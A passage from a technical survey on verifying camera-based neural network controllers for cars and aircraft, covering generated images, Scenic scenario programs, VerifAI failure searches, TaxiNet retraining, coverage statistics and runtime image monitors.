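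Hsieh and colleagues also tested a lane-keeping car on images from three types of road, by day and at dawn. In several cells, more than 90% of the estimates fell inside the set. Few did near the centre of the lane, because the safety condition required the car's error never to grow, and any deviation increases the error of a perfectly centred car. They point out that these percentages are not probabilities of safe driving, since the test images may not match those the car would encounter.

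This approach permits any change in the image, including ones nobody has thought of, as long as the estimate stays within its limits. But the proof does not establish which weather or lighting would keep the estimates there. To address part of this gap, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, replace fixed limits with confidence intervals for the probability of each error. They then use data from a new environment to calculate how likely the error rates there are to lie within those intervals.

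If the scene is simple enough, a formula that maps states to images can replace a learned generator, as in Santa Cruz and Shoukry's landing work. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) builds such a formula from geometric changes and covers only those changes.

### What a physical parameter adds

Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models* that learned latent variables are of limited use in safety verification because they do not correspond directly to physical quantities. The braking results support this. A road engineer can compare the claim "safe for all sun altitudes from 0 to 90 degrees" with the car's operational design domain, or object that it leaves out night, rain and the compass direction of the sun. A claim about four latent variables between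 −0.01 and 0.01 is harder to assess, because nobody can tell whether that range includes dusk.

A physical parameter is also useful after the proof, because a monitor could check whether its current value is within the verified range, as with the aircraft's landing cone. A car can calculate the sun's altitude, for example, from its position and the time.

However, the renderer may draw a given sun altitude incorrectly. It learned the effect of the sun from 150 drives in one simulated town, and Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee relates it to the camera it replaces. Its accuracy is easier to test because sun altitude is a measurable physical quantity. An engineer can photograph a real road at a known sun altitude and compare the photo with the renderer's image for the same state.

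The verifier also lets the sun's altitude change at every step, whereas a reader would naturally take the claim to mean a fixed sun, as in each training drive. In the verifier's model, the sun can jump from the horizon to overhead twenty times per second. Cells that pass are therefore also safe under a steady sun, but some cells may fail only because of these impossible jumps. To avoid this, the engineer could treat the altitude as a third state variable that never changes and divide it into nine bands of 10 degrees. That would give 90,000 cells, each with a narrower set of images, and would show which of the original cells are safe only when the sun is high.

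## Scenario description languages as specifications of what a camera may see

The braking renderer draws a single stationary car. A city street contains many objects whose positions depend on one another, because cars keep to lanes and do not overlap. A box of parameter ranges describes such scenes badly. Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2019) point out in *Scenic* that if a dozen cars could each take any position and heading, some would face sideways and others would overlap. They designed a programming language, also called Scenic, for specifying which scenes are allowed. A simulator then turns each scene into an image, so its rendering software replaces g and the program replaces the parameter range K.

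### A program for a car ahead

The program below describes a camera car with another car in front of it. It omits a first line that loads the road map and object types.

```
param time = Range(6, 18)
param weather = Uniform('clear', 'rain', 'fog')
gap = Range(5, 40)
ego = new Car on road
lead = new Car ahead of ego by gap,
    facing Range(-5, 5) deg relative to roadDirection
require (distance from ego to intersection) > 30
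require[0.9] gap < 25
```

- The `param` lines pick a time between 6:00 and 18:00 and one of three kinds of weather, all equally likely. Scenic attaches no meaning to these values and passes them to the simulator.
- `gap` is a distance between 5 and 40 metres.
- `ego` is the car that carries the camera. It stands at a random point on the road and, by default, faces in the direction of traffic.
- `lead` is a second car, placed that distance ahead and turned by up to 5 degrees from the direction of the road.
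- The first `require` is a *hard requirement*, which every scene must meet.
- The second is a *soft requirement*, which must hold in at least 90% of scenes.

Scenic also applies default requirements that the program does not state. Every object must lie within the permitted area, overlap no other object and be visible from the camera car.

The software produces a scene by drawing random values until they meet every requirement. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in a longer paper also titled *Scenic*, report that reasonable programs needed at most several hundred attempts, or a few seconds, per scene. To reduce the number of attempts, the software first rules out positions that cannot work, such as points so close to the edge of the road that the car would extend past it.

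A program therefore defines a probability distribution over scenes. If $P_0$ is the distribution under the hard requirements alone, the soft requirement changes it to

$$P = 0.9\,P_0(\,\cdot \mid \text{gap}<25) + 0.1\,P_0.$$

If gaps are evenly spread under $P_0$, 57% of them are below 25 metres, and the soft requirement raises this to 96%. The formula holds if the software decides once per scene whether to enforce the requirement. If it decided again at each attempt, attempts without the requirement would succeed more often, and a condition that holds by chance in 10% of scenes would hold in only 53% of the generated scenes instead of the specified 90%.

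The program specifies both a set of scenes and how often each kind occurs. A proof over all scenes would depend only on the set. The hard requirement removes scenes from that set, whereas the soft one only makes wide gaps rarer. A failure rate also depends on the frequencies. If a network failed in every foggy scene and nowhere else, it would fail in a third of the scenes from this program, but in only 1% of the scenes on a road that is foggy 1% of the time.

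Some commands suit testing better than proof. For example, `mutate` adds normally distributed noise to an object's position and heading. This noise can be arbitrarily large, so the set of possible scenes includes every position that the requirements permit, however unlikely.

The 2020 version of the language also describes movement. A *behaviour* sets an object's actions at each time step, such as following a lane and braking when an obstacle comes within 5 metres. The simulator calculates the resulting motion, so the program specifies the rules for each object's actions but not its exact path.

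### Testing and retraining a car detector

Fremont and colleagues used the video game Grand Theft Auto V to render scenes for SqueezeDet, a network that draws boxes around cars. They trained it on 4,000 images generated from programs with one to four cars, then wrote narrower programs to test it under specific conditions. On sunny scenes at noon, 85.7% of its boxes were correct, compared with 72.8% on rainy scenes at midnight. It found over 92% of the cars in both conditions, so rain and darkness mainly added wrong boxes.

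Programs can also produce training images of rare cases. In one experiment, researchers replaced 250 of 5,000 training images with scenes in which one car partly hides another. On such scenes, the share of correct boxes rose from 62.8% to 68.9%, although it varied by several points between training runs. Performance on ordinary scenes did not change.

A third use is to find the cause of a mistake. The detector reported three cars in an image that contained one. The researchers wrote programs that kept most of the scene fixed and varied the rest. With a different car model and colour, 80.3% of the detector's boxes were correct, but with a different background only 50.5% were. Further programs showed that the car's closeness to the camera also mattered. Replacing a tenth of the training images with scenes of close cars raised the share of correct boxes on a general test set from 82.9% to 87.4%,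 although the share of cars found fell from 92.7% to 91.6%. Using cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the original image instead lowered the share of correct boxes to 78.7%.

### Searching for failures with VerifAI

Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019), in *VERIFAI*, describe a toolkit that searches a space of scenes for failures. VerifAI works in a loop:

1. It chooses a scene that the program allows.
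2. It runs the whole system in the simulator.
3. It calculates the *robustness* of the run, a number that is positive if the system met its requirement and negative if it did not. If an aircraft must stay within 1.5 metres of a line, the robustness is 1.5 metres minus its largest deviation.
4. It records the result and can use it to choose the next scene.

The simplest search draws scenes at random. A *Halton* search spreads them evenly over the ranges. A *cross-entropy* search shifts the distribution toward values that gave low robustness, so failures become more common as the search continues.

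Fremont and colleagues used VerifAI to test a self-driving program in CARLA as it turned right while another car ran a red light. The two cars had to stay more than 5 metres apart. The program failed in about 21% of 2,000 runs on one map and 17% of 2,000 on another. It failed most often at junctions of four-lane roads with a turning radius of about 6.5 metres, where both cars tended to merge into the same lane. This system had no camera, so the failures came from its planning and control.

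### Redesigning the taxiing network

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* applies the same tools to Boeing's TaxiNet. Boeing gave the network to a team at Berkeley without describing its training images, so the team did not know in advance where the network might be weak.

The team's Scenic program had six parameters: the aircraft's distance along the runway (up to 2,000 metres), its distance from the centreline (up to 8 metres), its heading (up to 30 degrees off), the time of day (6:00 to 18:00), the cloud type (six options) and the amount of rain. Two thirds of the scenes were dry, and the rainy ones used only cloud types that can produce rain. In each 30-second run in the X-Plane simulator, the aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in the first 10 seconds and stay there.

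The original network met this requirement in 55.2% of more than 4,000 random runs, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1%. When the team replaced the network's estimates with the true position and heading, the controller met the requirement in every case that had failed. All of the failures therefore came from the network, and the team traced many of them to three conditions:

- In the early morning, the light was too dim.
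- On clear afternoons, the aircraft's own shadow moved across the picture. The team confirmed this cause by switching off shadows in the simulator, which removed the afternoon fluctuations.
- About 1,450 metres along, another runway crosses this one and interrupts its markings. Aircraft that started near this point veered off the runway.

The taxiing proofs that used generated camera images could not have revealed these problems, because the image generator was trained on 200 metres of one runway in fixed weather and light.

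The team then trained new networks on images from the program, using as many images as Boeing had.

| Network | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra scenes near the crossing and the runway's start | 86% | 0.5% |

With about 4,000 runs per network, the difference between 0.6% and 0.5% is only about four runs and could easily be due to chance. The large improvement over the original network is real for these scenes, but part of it comes from training on the same kind of data as the test, because the same program supplied both the new training images and the test scenes.

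The last network did better at the crossing but still strayed by several metres there, and it did worse than the other retrained networks on the rest of the runway. Training the first retrained network further, with pictures of the crossing added to its data, lowered its success rate from 82% to 73%.

A cross-entropy search would also have found the crossing automatically. After about 1,200 runs on the first retrained network, the search placed 79% of its starting positions between 1,400 and 1,600 metres.

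### Finding real images that fit a program

A failure in a simulator may come from the artificial images rather than the situation. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to find real photographs of the same situation, so that an engineer can also test the network on them. An image *matches* a scenario program if the program could have produced its labels, which list the position, heading and type of each object. Extra objects in the image do not prevent a match.

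The algorithm tries every way of pairing the program's objects with the labelled ones. For each pairing, a constraint solver checks each feature after the features it depends on. For the program above, the solver would first check that the camera car is on the road, then that another car is 5 to 40 metres ahead of it, and then that the other car's heading is within the permitted range.

The researchers tested five programs on 700 street images from Boston. The algorithm found all 49 matches that three people had agreed on, plus 20 more. Twelve of those 20 were correct matches that the people had missed. The other eight came from wrong labels, such as one that placed a pedestrian in the intersection when they were on the pavement.

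The comparison uses labels rather than pixels, and features missing from the labels don't affect the result. These labels did not include the weather, so a search for cars in fog would also return cars in sunshine.

*Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to video, where the objects must also behave as the program allows. The algorithm judged 16 of 20 videos correctly, compared with 12 and 9 for two general-purpose AI models from 2024. The test was small, those models are now outdated, and they had to work from the video itself while the algorithm received labels. The algorithm's errors again came from wrong labels, such as a car turning left whose label switched to a right turn. The number of possible pairings also grows quickly with the number of objects. Eight objects have 40,320 possible pairings, and the search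 with that many exceeded its 10-second limit.

### Combining tests, proofs and assumptions

When a system is tested only as a whole, changing any component makes the earlier tests out of date. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) divides the system into components and gives each one a *contract*, which consists of an assumption and a guarantee that must hold whenever the assumption does. An engineer can support a contract with simulated tests, a proof checked by the Lean 4 software, or an outside source such as a manufacturer's specification.

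Vin and colleagues' main example is a car that must stay more than 5 metres behind the car in front, at speeds of up to 5.4 metres per second. To estimate the distance, it takes the median of three readings, from a radar, a laser and a camera. The radar's specification applies if the car in front is at least 1.8 metres wide, and the laser's applies in clear weather. When both apply, the radar and laser readings are within 0.1 metres of the true distance. The median is then also within 0.1 metres, whatever the camera's reading is. They proved this step in Lean.

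Both specifications apply in about 35% of the scenes, which therefore need no testing. If w is this share and $p_{\text{test}}$ is the lower limit from tests on the other scenes, the distance estimate is accurate with probability at least

$$w + (1-w)\,p_{\text{test}} = 0.35 + 0.65 \times 0.9334 = 0.957.$$

ScenicProver pools the counts from both groups instead, which gives a slightly lower limit of 95.59%. The researchers also assume that the brakes perform as stated in at least 99% of runs. Perception then fails in at most 4.41% of runs and the brakes in at most 1%, so one or both fail in at most 5.41%. The car therefore keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of runs.

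Each of the two limits has 99.9% confidence, and multiplying these confidences gives 99.8% for this figure. Multiplying assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent, but adding the two 0.1% chances of error gives a total of at most 0.2%, and so the same 99.8% confidence, without that assumption.

Eight hours of simulation without the sensor specifications gave a lower bound of 91.55%, which ScenicProver exceeded in 15 minutes when it used them. Vin and colleagues describe the baseline as a test of the whole system, but their detailed results show that it, like ScenicProver, tested the accuracy of the distance estimate and then added the same assumption about the brakes. Directly counting how often the car kept its distance might have given a higher bound, because a brief sensor error does not necessarily bring the cars too close.

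The second example, a drone that flies along a wall in wind, allows a more direct comparison. After eight hours, testing the whole drone gave a lower limit of 99.61% on the success rate, and the combined method gave 99.81%, both at 99.9% confidence. No simulated run failed in either analysis. The combined method did better because 53% of scenes satisfied the specifications for the sensors and for the drone's response to wind, so it counted them as successes without simulating them. The improvement therefore depends on those specifications being correct.

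The proofs for the car took significant time to write by hand. The AI tool Claude Code wrote the proofs for the drone in a few minutes, and Lean checked them, so their correctness does not depend on the AI.

ScenicProver can combine evidence about a camera and its network with evidence about the rest of a system, but neither example tests a network on images. The car's "camera" returns the true distance plus a small random error. Vin and colleagues state that their statistical results apply to the simulated system, and they leave the differences between the simulated and real systems to future work.

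### OpenSCENARIO

The standards organisation ASAM publishes the car industry's own scenario languages. OpenSCENARIO XML describes coordinated manoeuvres in detail, such as a car changing lanes in front of another. OpenSCENARIO DSL is a programming language that can also describe scenarios more abstractly. According to ASAM (2026), the current version of the DSL is 2.2.0, released on 19 March 2026. ASAM released version 1.4.0 of the XML format on 19 May. The XML format and the DSL began as versions 1 and 2 of a single standard, but they are incompatible. ASAM's *Backward compatibility* says that ASAM separated them to prevent confusion and plans to continue both.

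A caption in ASAM's *List of figures* refers to the set of traces that an OpenSCENARIO model accepts, where a trace is a record of how a scene develops. Such a set is closer to the sets that a verifier uses than what Scenic describes. It is enough to decide whether the model accepts a particular run, but an engineer who wants a failure rate must also specify how often each kind of run occurs.

### Found failures, failure rates and proofs

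Fremont and colleagues point out that a system combined with a Scenic program forms a closed program, about which one could in principle prove properties. For a system with a camera, the proof would have to cover the renderer. A game engine uses a lot of code to sort surfaces, cast shadows and draw rain. No verifier described here can bound that code, and the code of Grand Theft Auto V is not public. The methods that do bound a renderer work on much simpler ones, such as those built from clouds of coloured blobs or small neural networks.

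In practice, work with scenario programs produces weaker results. A failing run proves that the system violates its requirement in the simulator, but a search that finds no failure does not show that none exists. For example, if a system fails in one scene in 10,000, then 4,000 random runs have a 67% chance of missing every failure.

Random runs can also give a statistical bound on the failure rate, as in ScenicProver, but only for the distribution that the program defines. TaxiNet's rate of 55.2% assumes that every hour of daylight is equally likely and that a third of runs are wet, which may not match any airport's schedule or climate. Runs from a cross-entropy search do not give a failure rate directly, because the search steers sampling towards failures.

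### What a program leaves out

The quantities in a scenario program, like the sun's altitude in the braking renderer, have a plain meaning that a road engineer can check. For example, the engineer could object to a minimum distance of 5 metres because cars stop closer than that in traffic. The engineer can also look at sampled images to see what the program allows.

But part of the specification is not written in the program. For example, `new Car on road` does not include a car that faces the wrong way or has crashed into another, because the default settings exclude both. The original version of Scenic counts an object as visible if it lies within a set distance and angle. This test does not account for fog, so a program can require the network to find a car that nobody could see in the image.

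The simulator determines what "fog" looks like in the program above, so the same program can specify different images in two simulators. The simulator also adds details that the program doesn't specify. In the TaxiNet study, none of the six parameters described shadows. The team discovered that shadows caused failures, but would have missed this in a simulator that, unlike X-Plane, doesn't draw them.

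X-Plane also restricted the program, because it seemed to draw no rain below a setting of about 25%. The team made 25% the minimum for wet scenes, which excludes light rain. A reviewer could easily mistake that minimum for a decision about when the aircraft may taxi.

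## Checking the generator or simulator against the real world

A specified set of images can omit images that the camera will record or include images that no camera would. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) encountered both problems in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, the paper that introduced the taxiing proof. One of their candidate generators seemed to produce only views between the dashes of the centreline, so its images lacked large parts of the dashes. The generator they chose produced the artefacts that led them to narrow its latent range.

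A proof can succeed even if the set is missing real images, just as it can when a parameter range is too narrow. The certificate is still true, but it does not cover the missing images, and the verifier's output does not warn that they are missing. Impossible images in the set can slow a proof or make it fail, and an engineer may then reject or retrain a good network. If the proof succeeds, it still holds for every real image in the set.

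*Coverage*, or *recall*, is the share of real images that lie in the set or within a stated distance of it. *Precision* is the share of generated images that are realistic. Both are needed, because the set of all possible images has perfect coverage, but no useful network can be certified on it. Precision is perfect when the set contains a single photograph, but certifying a network on that set guarantees almost nothing about how it handles other images.

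### Distance to the nearest generated image

For a real image o recorded in state s, the distance to the nearest generated image is

$$d(o) = \min_{z \in Z} \|g(s,z) - o\|_2,$$

where Z is the range of the latent variables. Katz and colleagues used a neural network verifier to compute this distance for each training image. Their recall measure is the share of images with a distance of at most r, plotted for every r. A distance of 1 is equivalent to changing one pixel from white to black, or all 128 pixels by 0.09 each. The generator that missed the dashes scored clearly worse than the one they chose. The worst match for the chosen generator was a slight error in the angle of the runway's edge line, in a state near the limits of the verified region.

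An ordinary search can show that an image is covered by finding any latent value that gives a close enough image. A verifier is necessary only to prove that no closer image exists.

Katz and colleagues measured recall on the generator's own training images, so the result may be better than it would be on new ones. Their "true" images also came from the X-Plane simulator, so the measure compares the generator only with the simulator, and a second comparison is needed between the simulator and a camera. The distance bounds from the two comparisons add, so if every camera image is within 0.3 of a simulated one, and every simulated image is within 0.2 of a generated one, then every camera image is within 0.5 of a generated one.

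As in the theorem of Ma and colleagues, the proof must also cover everything within the tolerance r of a generated image:

$$\text{for every } s,\ z \text{ and } e \text{ with } \|e\|_2 \le r:\quad f(g(s,z)+e) \text{ has the required property.}$$

This can be hard to satisfy. The taxiing generator's pixel error, measured as a distance, is about 0.46, compared with at most 0.32 for the noise that steered the earlier controller off the taxiway. The generator's nearest images may be closer, since Akinwande and colleagues did not search for the best latent values when they measured the error. But if the tolerance needed for good coverage is much larger than 0.32, the set probably contains images with similar noise, and no proof can succeed.

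Earlier comparisons of braking generators used average scores such as pixel error and structural similarity, which take less computation. These scores help in choosing between generators, but they do not bound the error for any one image. Averaging also gives equal weight to the sky and the lane markings.

### Comparing the controller's responses

Geng and colleagues point out that a replacement for the camera needs to match it only in what affects the controller's actions. To find the pixels that matter, they cover one small patch of an image at a time and measure how much the controller's action changes. They then train the generator with more weight on errors in those pixels, accepting a poorer background.

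The same idea suggests a more direct check of the taxiing proof. For each cell of positions and headings, the verifier computes a range of steering angles, and the rest of the proof uses only that range. An engineer can therefore record a real image at a known position and heading, run the controller on it and see whether the steering angle lies in the range for that cell. If it does, the proof applies to that step, even if the image looks nothing like a generated one. If the angle falls slightly outside the range, the engineer can widen all the ranges by a fixed amount and repeat the search for safe cells. This requires no proof of robustness to pixel noise. Each new controller needs a new check, but the engineer can reuse the same images.

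Katz and colleagues informally compared the controller's behavior on generated and X-Plane images. Its estimates had similar errors on both, and runs from nine starting positions followed similar paths. However, nine runs would probably miss a rare mismatch. The rejected fog formula shows why such comparisons are worth making, since its pixel values matched the simulator's fairly well but the network responded differently to the two sets of images.

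### Looking at the images

People can judge precision by looking at samples from the generator. Katz and colleagues noticed the artefacts when they analysed their first verification results. They report that narrowing the latent range did not significantly worsen recall.

Reviewing counterexamples, as Wu and colleagues recommend, works only when verification fails, because a successful proof produces no image to examine. Coverage has to be measured from real images, since a person who looks at a thousand good pictures of a dry runway may not notice that none of them shows a wet one.

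### Whether simulated results recur in reality

A more convincing test would recreate cases predicted by a simulator or generator in the real world and compare the outcomes. Akinwande and colleagues cite *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) for their claim that failures found in world models transfer to real systems. That paper did not check whether failures found in simulation also occurred on a real robot. It describes a detector that learns what successful robot runs look like and raises an alarm when its predictions become uncertain. The researchers tested the detector separately on a simulated task and on recordings of a real two-armed robot handling cables.

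One way to check a simulator is to match real photographs to scenario programs, as Kim and colleagues do. To support a certificate, an engineer has to recreate cases from the certified region in the real world and look for failures there. If simulated failures recur on the road, the simulator is a good tool for finding faults, but the network could still fail on the road in cases that pass in simulation.

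### How many images a coverage claim needs

Suppose an engineer compares n new images with the specified set and finds all of them covered. If the images are independent draws from the conditions of use, and a share p of such images is uncovered, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still gives a chance of at least 5% is the upper limit at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

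For 300 images, the limit is 1%. If 3 of the 300 were uncovered, it would be about 2.6%.

The taxiing controller uses 16 images in the 16 seconds the aircraft takes to settle near the centreline. If each image has a 1% chance of being uncovered, independently of the others, the chance of at least one uncovered image is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. To show that this chance is at most 1%, the engineer needs about 4,800 images with no misses.

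Images within a run are usually not independent, because the same shadow or patch of wet tarmac can appear in many of them. The estimate for a future run still holds, since the chance of at least one uncovered image is at most the sum of the 16 separate chances, which is 16%. Dependence among the test images is more harmful, because 300 images from only 10 runs amount to 10 independent observations if a problem such as low sun affects whole runs.

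| Test result, with every image covered | Limit on uncovered images | Limit on 16-image runs with an uncovered image |
|---|---|---|
| 300 independent images | 1.0% | 15% |
| 4,800 independent images | 0.06% | 1.0% |
| 300 independent runs of 16 images | – | 1.0% |
| 10 runs of 30 images, if problems affect whole runs | 26% | 26% |

Testing 300 whole runs uses the same 4,800 images and gives the 1% limit without assuming that images within a run are independent. This advantage grows with longer runs. If a braking controller takes 20 images per second, a ten-second run contains 200 images. Establishing a 1% limit would then require about 60,000 independent images, or 300 whole runs as before.

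The controller may still respond correctly to an uncovered image, but the proof does not guarantee it. The limits also apply only to the conditions in which the engineer collected the test images, so images collected only in summer provide no limit for winter.

The engineer can fix the tolerance in advance or set it to the largest distance found among the 300 images. Either way, the limit is 1% at 95% confidence. *Conformal prediction* similarly sets a threshold from held-out cases, so that a new case from the same source exceeds it with at most a stated probability. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies such thresholds in a closed-loop analysis. The method divides the states into regions, finds a limit on the perception network's error in each one, and computes reachable sets from those limits.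 It needs no generated images, but the result is statistical, and the limits may not hold in new weather.

Other recent work gives bounds on errors in simulated motion. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, compare a simple mathematical model f with a detailed simulator that includes random effects w. For each state x and command u, they compute a limit γ on the difference between the model's next state and the simulator's average one:

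$$|\,\mathbb{E}_w \hat f(x,u,w) - f(x,u)\,| \le \gamma(x,u).$$

Sangeerth and colleagues measure the difference at sampled states and choose a bound γ that is above the results. They then add one allowance for the states between samples and another for estimating the average difference from a limited number of runs. Accounting for randomness matters in practice. A controller from an earlier method that ignored it collided in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs. But γ limits only the average difference, so a single run can differ by more. The bound also doesn't cover the gap between the simulator and reality, which they assume is small.

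*SPiDR* (2025) gives a high-probability bound on the distance between simulated and real motion. Its main term measures how much the simulated outcomes spread for the same state and command. Another term does not shrink with more samples, so sampling alone cannot bring the bound to zero. Both methods could support the equations of motion in a closed-loop proof, but the camera images would still need a separate check.

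### Whether the problem has only moved

Wu and colleagues call it an "obvious limitation" of their approach that the guarantee depends on the quality of the generator. A critic could go further and argue that verification has only moved the problem:

1. The proof covers the images that the generator can draw.
2. No proof connects those images to the ones that a camera records.
3. The generator learned from limited data, like the network it helps to verify.
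4. Doubt about the network has therefore become doubt about the generator.

The proof covers only the generator's images. All formal proofs about physical systems rest on a model, and the taxiing proof also relies on equations of motion in which the tyres never slip. Using a pixel-distance ball to support a claim about fog also means assuming that foggy images lie in the ball, which is false for any ball small enough to certify. But some models are better tested than others. Engineers have used the equations of motion on many vehicles and know when they become inaccurate, while the taxiing generator has been compared with simulated images of 200 metres of one runway.

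There is also no formal connection between the generator and the camera, but a coverage test provides a statistical one. A harder objection is that the same real runs could bound the failure rate equally well without any proof. Suppose the engineer has a budget for 300 runs. If the generator covers every image in them, the engineer can conclude that at most about 1% of runs contain an uncovered image, and the proof then implies that at most about 1% end in failure. But the engineer could instead ignore the generator and check whether the aircraft stays on the runway. If it does in all 300 runs, the engineer can conclude with the same confidence that at most about 1% of runs end in failure.

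For one controller in fixed conditions, the proof therefore adds nothing to that number, but it helps in other ways. A pilot can taxi to chosen positions to record images, including positions near the runway's edge where testing the controller would be dangerous. The proof then covers every starting state in the safe cells and every sequence of covered images, including sequences too rare to appear in 300 runs. The engineer can also reuse the images to check the next version of the controller. But the share of uncovered images depends on where the aircraft goes. If all the uncovered images lie near the edge, a controller that spends more time there will encounter more of them, so the engineer needs enough test images in each part of the state space.

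The generator's limited data matters more because people can't easily see what it failed to learn. They can spot strange images in its samples, but the samples don't show which images are missing. Physical parameters make gaps easier to find because people can dispute their ranges, but someone still has to think of the missing condition. The TaxiNet scenario program, for example, had no parameter for shadows.

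Geometric formulas don't need to be learned from data, at least in simple scenes. Estornell and colleagues split a scene into separate objects, compute bounds on each one as it moves or turns, and blend the results into a full image. The method's assumptions are easier to inspect than a generator's weights, but the researchers tested it only on simple control tasks such as balancing a pole.

The most serious difficulty is that the taxiing controller's training data, its generator's training data and the images in the recall test all came from X-Plane. If X-Plane draws wet tarmac without reflections, the controller has never learned to handle reflections, the generator cannot draw them, and the recall test has no images that would reveal the gap. The test images need to come from a real camera, preferably collected by people who did not build the generator, because held-out X-Plane images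 would also lack reflections. Akinwande and colleagues plan to train their generators on real camera data instead of simulator images, but they would still need separate real images for the test.

A generator that has passed such a test could be used to verify many networks, which would spread the effort of testing it. Geng and colleagues' generator is tied to one controller, but it can be reused for many proofs about that controller because its training data does not depend on the property or the starting states. However, every certificate that relies on a shared generator has the same gaps. If the generator leaves out low sun, for example, all the networks verified with it could fail at the same time when the sun is low.

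The critic is therefore right that the doubt has moved, but the new doubt can be easier to resolve. Comparing a generator's images with real ones in known states is simpler than testing a vehicle's decisions over every possible run. This helps only if the comparison uses real images, and the published comparisons for the taxiing and braking proofs use simulated ones, so the critic's argument largely stands.

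### Rejecting images outside the set

A *runtime monitor* checks each image or reading while the system is operating and can reject it. If the monitor rejected every uncovered image and the vehicle had a safe fallback, a gap in coverage would interrupt the run without making it unsafe. In the earlier example, up to 15% of the 16-second taxi runs could be interrupted. The fallback needs its own analysis. For example, if the braking system's monitor rejects an image 10 metres from the obstacle, full braking can prevent a crash only if the car is travelling at less than about 12 metres per second.

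The most direct monitor would search the latent variables for a generated image within the tolerance of the real one. A match proves that the real image is covered, provided that the monitor has an independent measurement of the state. Otherwise, it might match a picture taken 3 metres left of centre to one generated for 2 metres, and the proof would apply to the wrong position. The search also has to finish before the next command is due.

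Monitors in use today are simpler. Dario and colleagues tested three kinds with a network that detects runways. The first is the landing-cone check described earlier. The second computes an image's brightness, saturation, entropy and number of edges, and rejects images whose values are extreme compared with the training images. The third checks the network's internal features for patterns unlike those of its correct detections. The table shows results on 2,212 synthetic images, with percentages recalculated from the published rates.

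| Monitor | Images rejected | Detector's errors caught | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Landing cone | 20.5% | 23% | 19.6% |
| Image statistics | 19.1% | 20% | 19.9% |
| Internal features | 10.6% | 20% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 17.7% |

The combined monitors did only slightly better than chance, since rejecting 40.8% of the images at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. They also rejected 39% of the images the detector handled correctly. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors still reduce availability too much for safety-critical systems.

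A certificate needs a monitor that rejects images the proof does not cover, but these figures measure how well the monitors predict errors. A monitor for a verified set is right to reject an image taken outside the landing cone even if the detector would have found the runway. The landing-cone monitor cannot detect fog or a dirty lens, because neither affects the aircraft's position. The monitor based on image statistics caught 96% of the errors in the strongest artificial fog, but it rejected 95% of all the foggy images. For a medium level of frosted blur, it caught only 16% of the errors. An image can have ordinary brightness and edges and still lie outside the verified set.

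Ward and colleagues' robot monitor illustrates how weak the guarantees from a small sample can be. They set its threshold by conformal prediction, using only successful runs, and reduce each run to its highest uncertainty score to avoid treating neighbouring video frames as independent. On the real robot, they had seven successful runs for setting the threshold, and seven successful and nine failed runs for testing. The monitor classified 92% of the test runs correctly on average. But with seven runs for setting the threshold, even using the highest score guarantees only that a new successful run has at most a one-in-eight chance of causing a false alarm. Lowering that limit to 1% would require 99 successful runs. Conformal prediction also gives no limit on missed failures, which matter more for safety. Even if the monitor had caught all nine failures, we could conclude with 95% confidence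 only that its detection rate was above 72%. Ward and colleagues add that changes in the environment, worn hardware or sensor drift can invalidate the false-alarm guarantee.

Another kind of monitor ignores the image and checks whether the network's output is physically possible. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, adapt a method that satellite navigation receivers use to detect faulty signals. Their network estimates the positions of the runway's four corners in the image, with a standard deviation for each coordinate. The monitor then works in three steps:

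1. It finds the aircraft position and attitude that best fit the four corners, given the runway's known dimensions.
2. It calculates where the corners should appear from that pose.
3. It compares these positions with the network's estimates and rejects the result if the differences are too large for the stated standard deviations.

In one case, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No pose could fit all four corners, so the monitor rejected the estimate. When the researchers introduced the same error into the rest of their validation data, the faulty estimates were clearly separate from the normal ones. (The printed algorithm compares a probability density with the threshold, which would reject good fits. The cumulative probability gives the test that the text describes.)

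This check can catch errors caused by conditions nobody listed, because it makes no assumption about what the image looks like. But it depends on the standard deviations, which Valentin and colleagues warn can be far too small on images unlike the training data. Four corners also give only eight coordinates, and the pose has six unknowns, so only two degrees of freedom are left for detecting a mistake. If the network shifts all four corners in the same direction, a slightly different camera angle fits them almost perfectly, and the monitor accepts the wrong pose.
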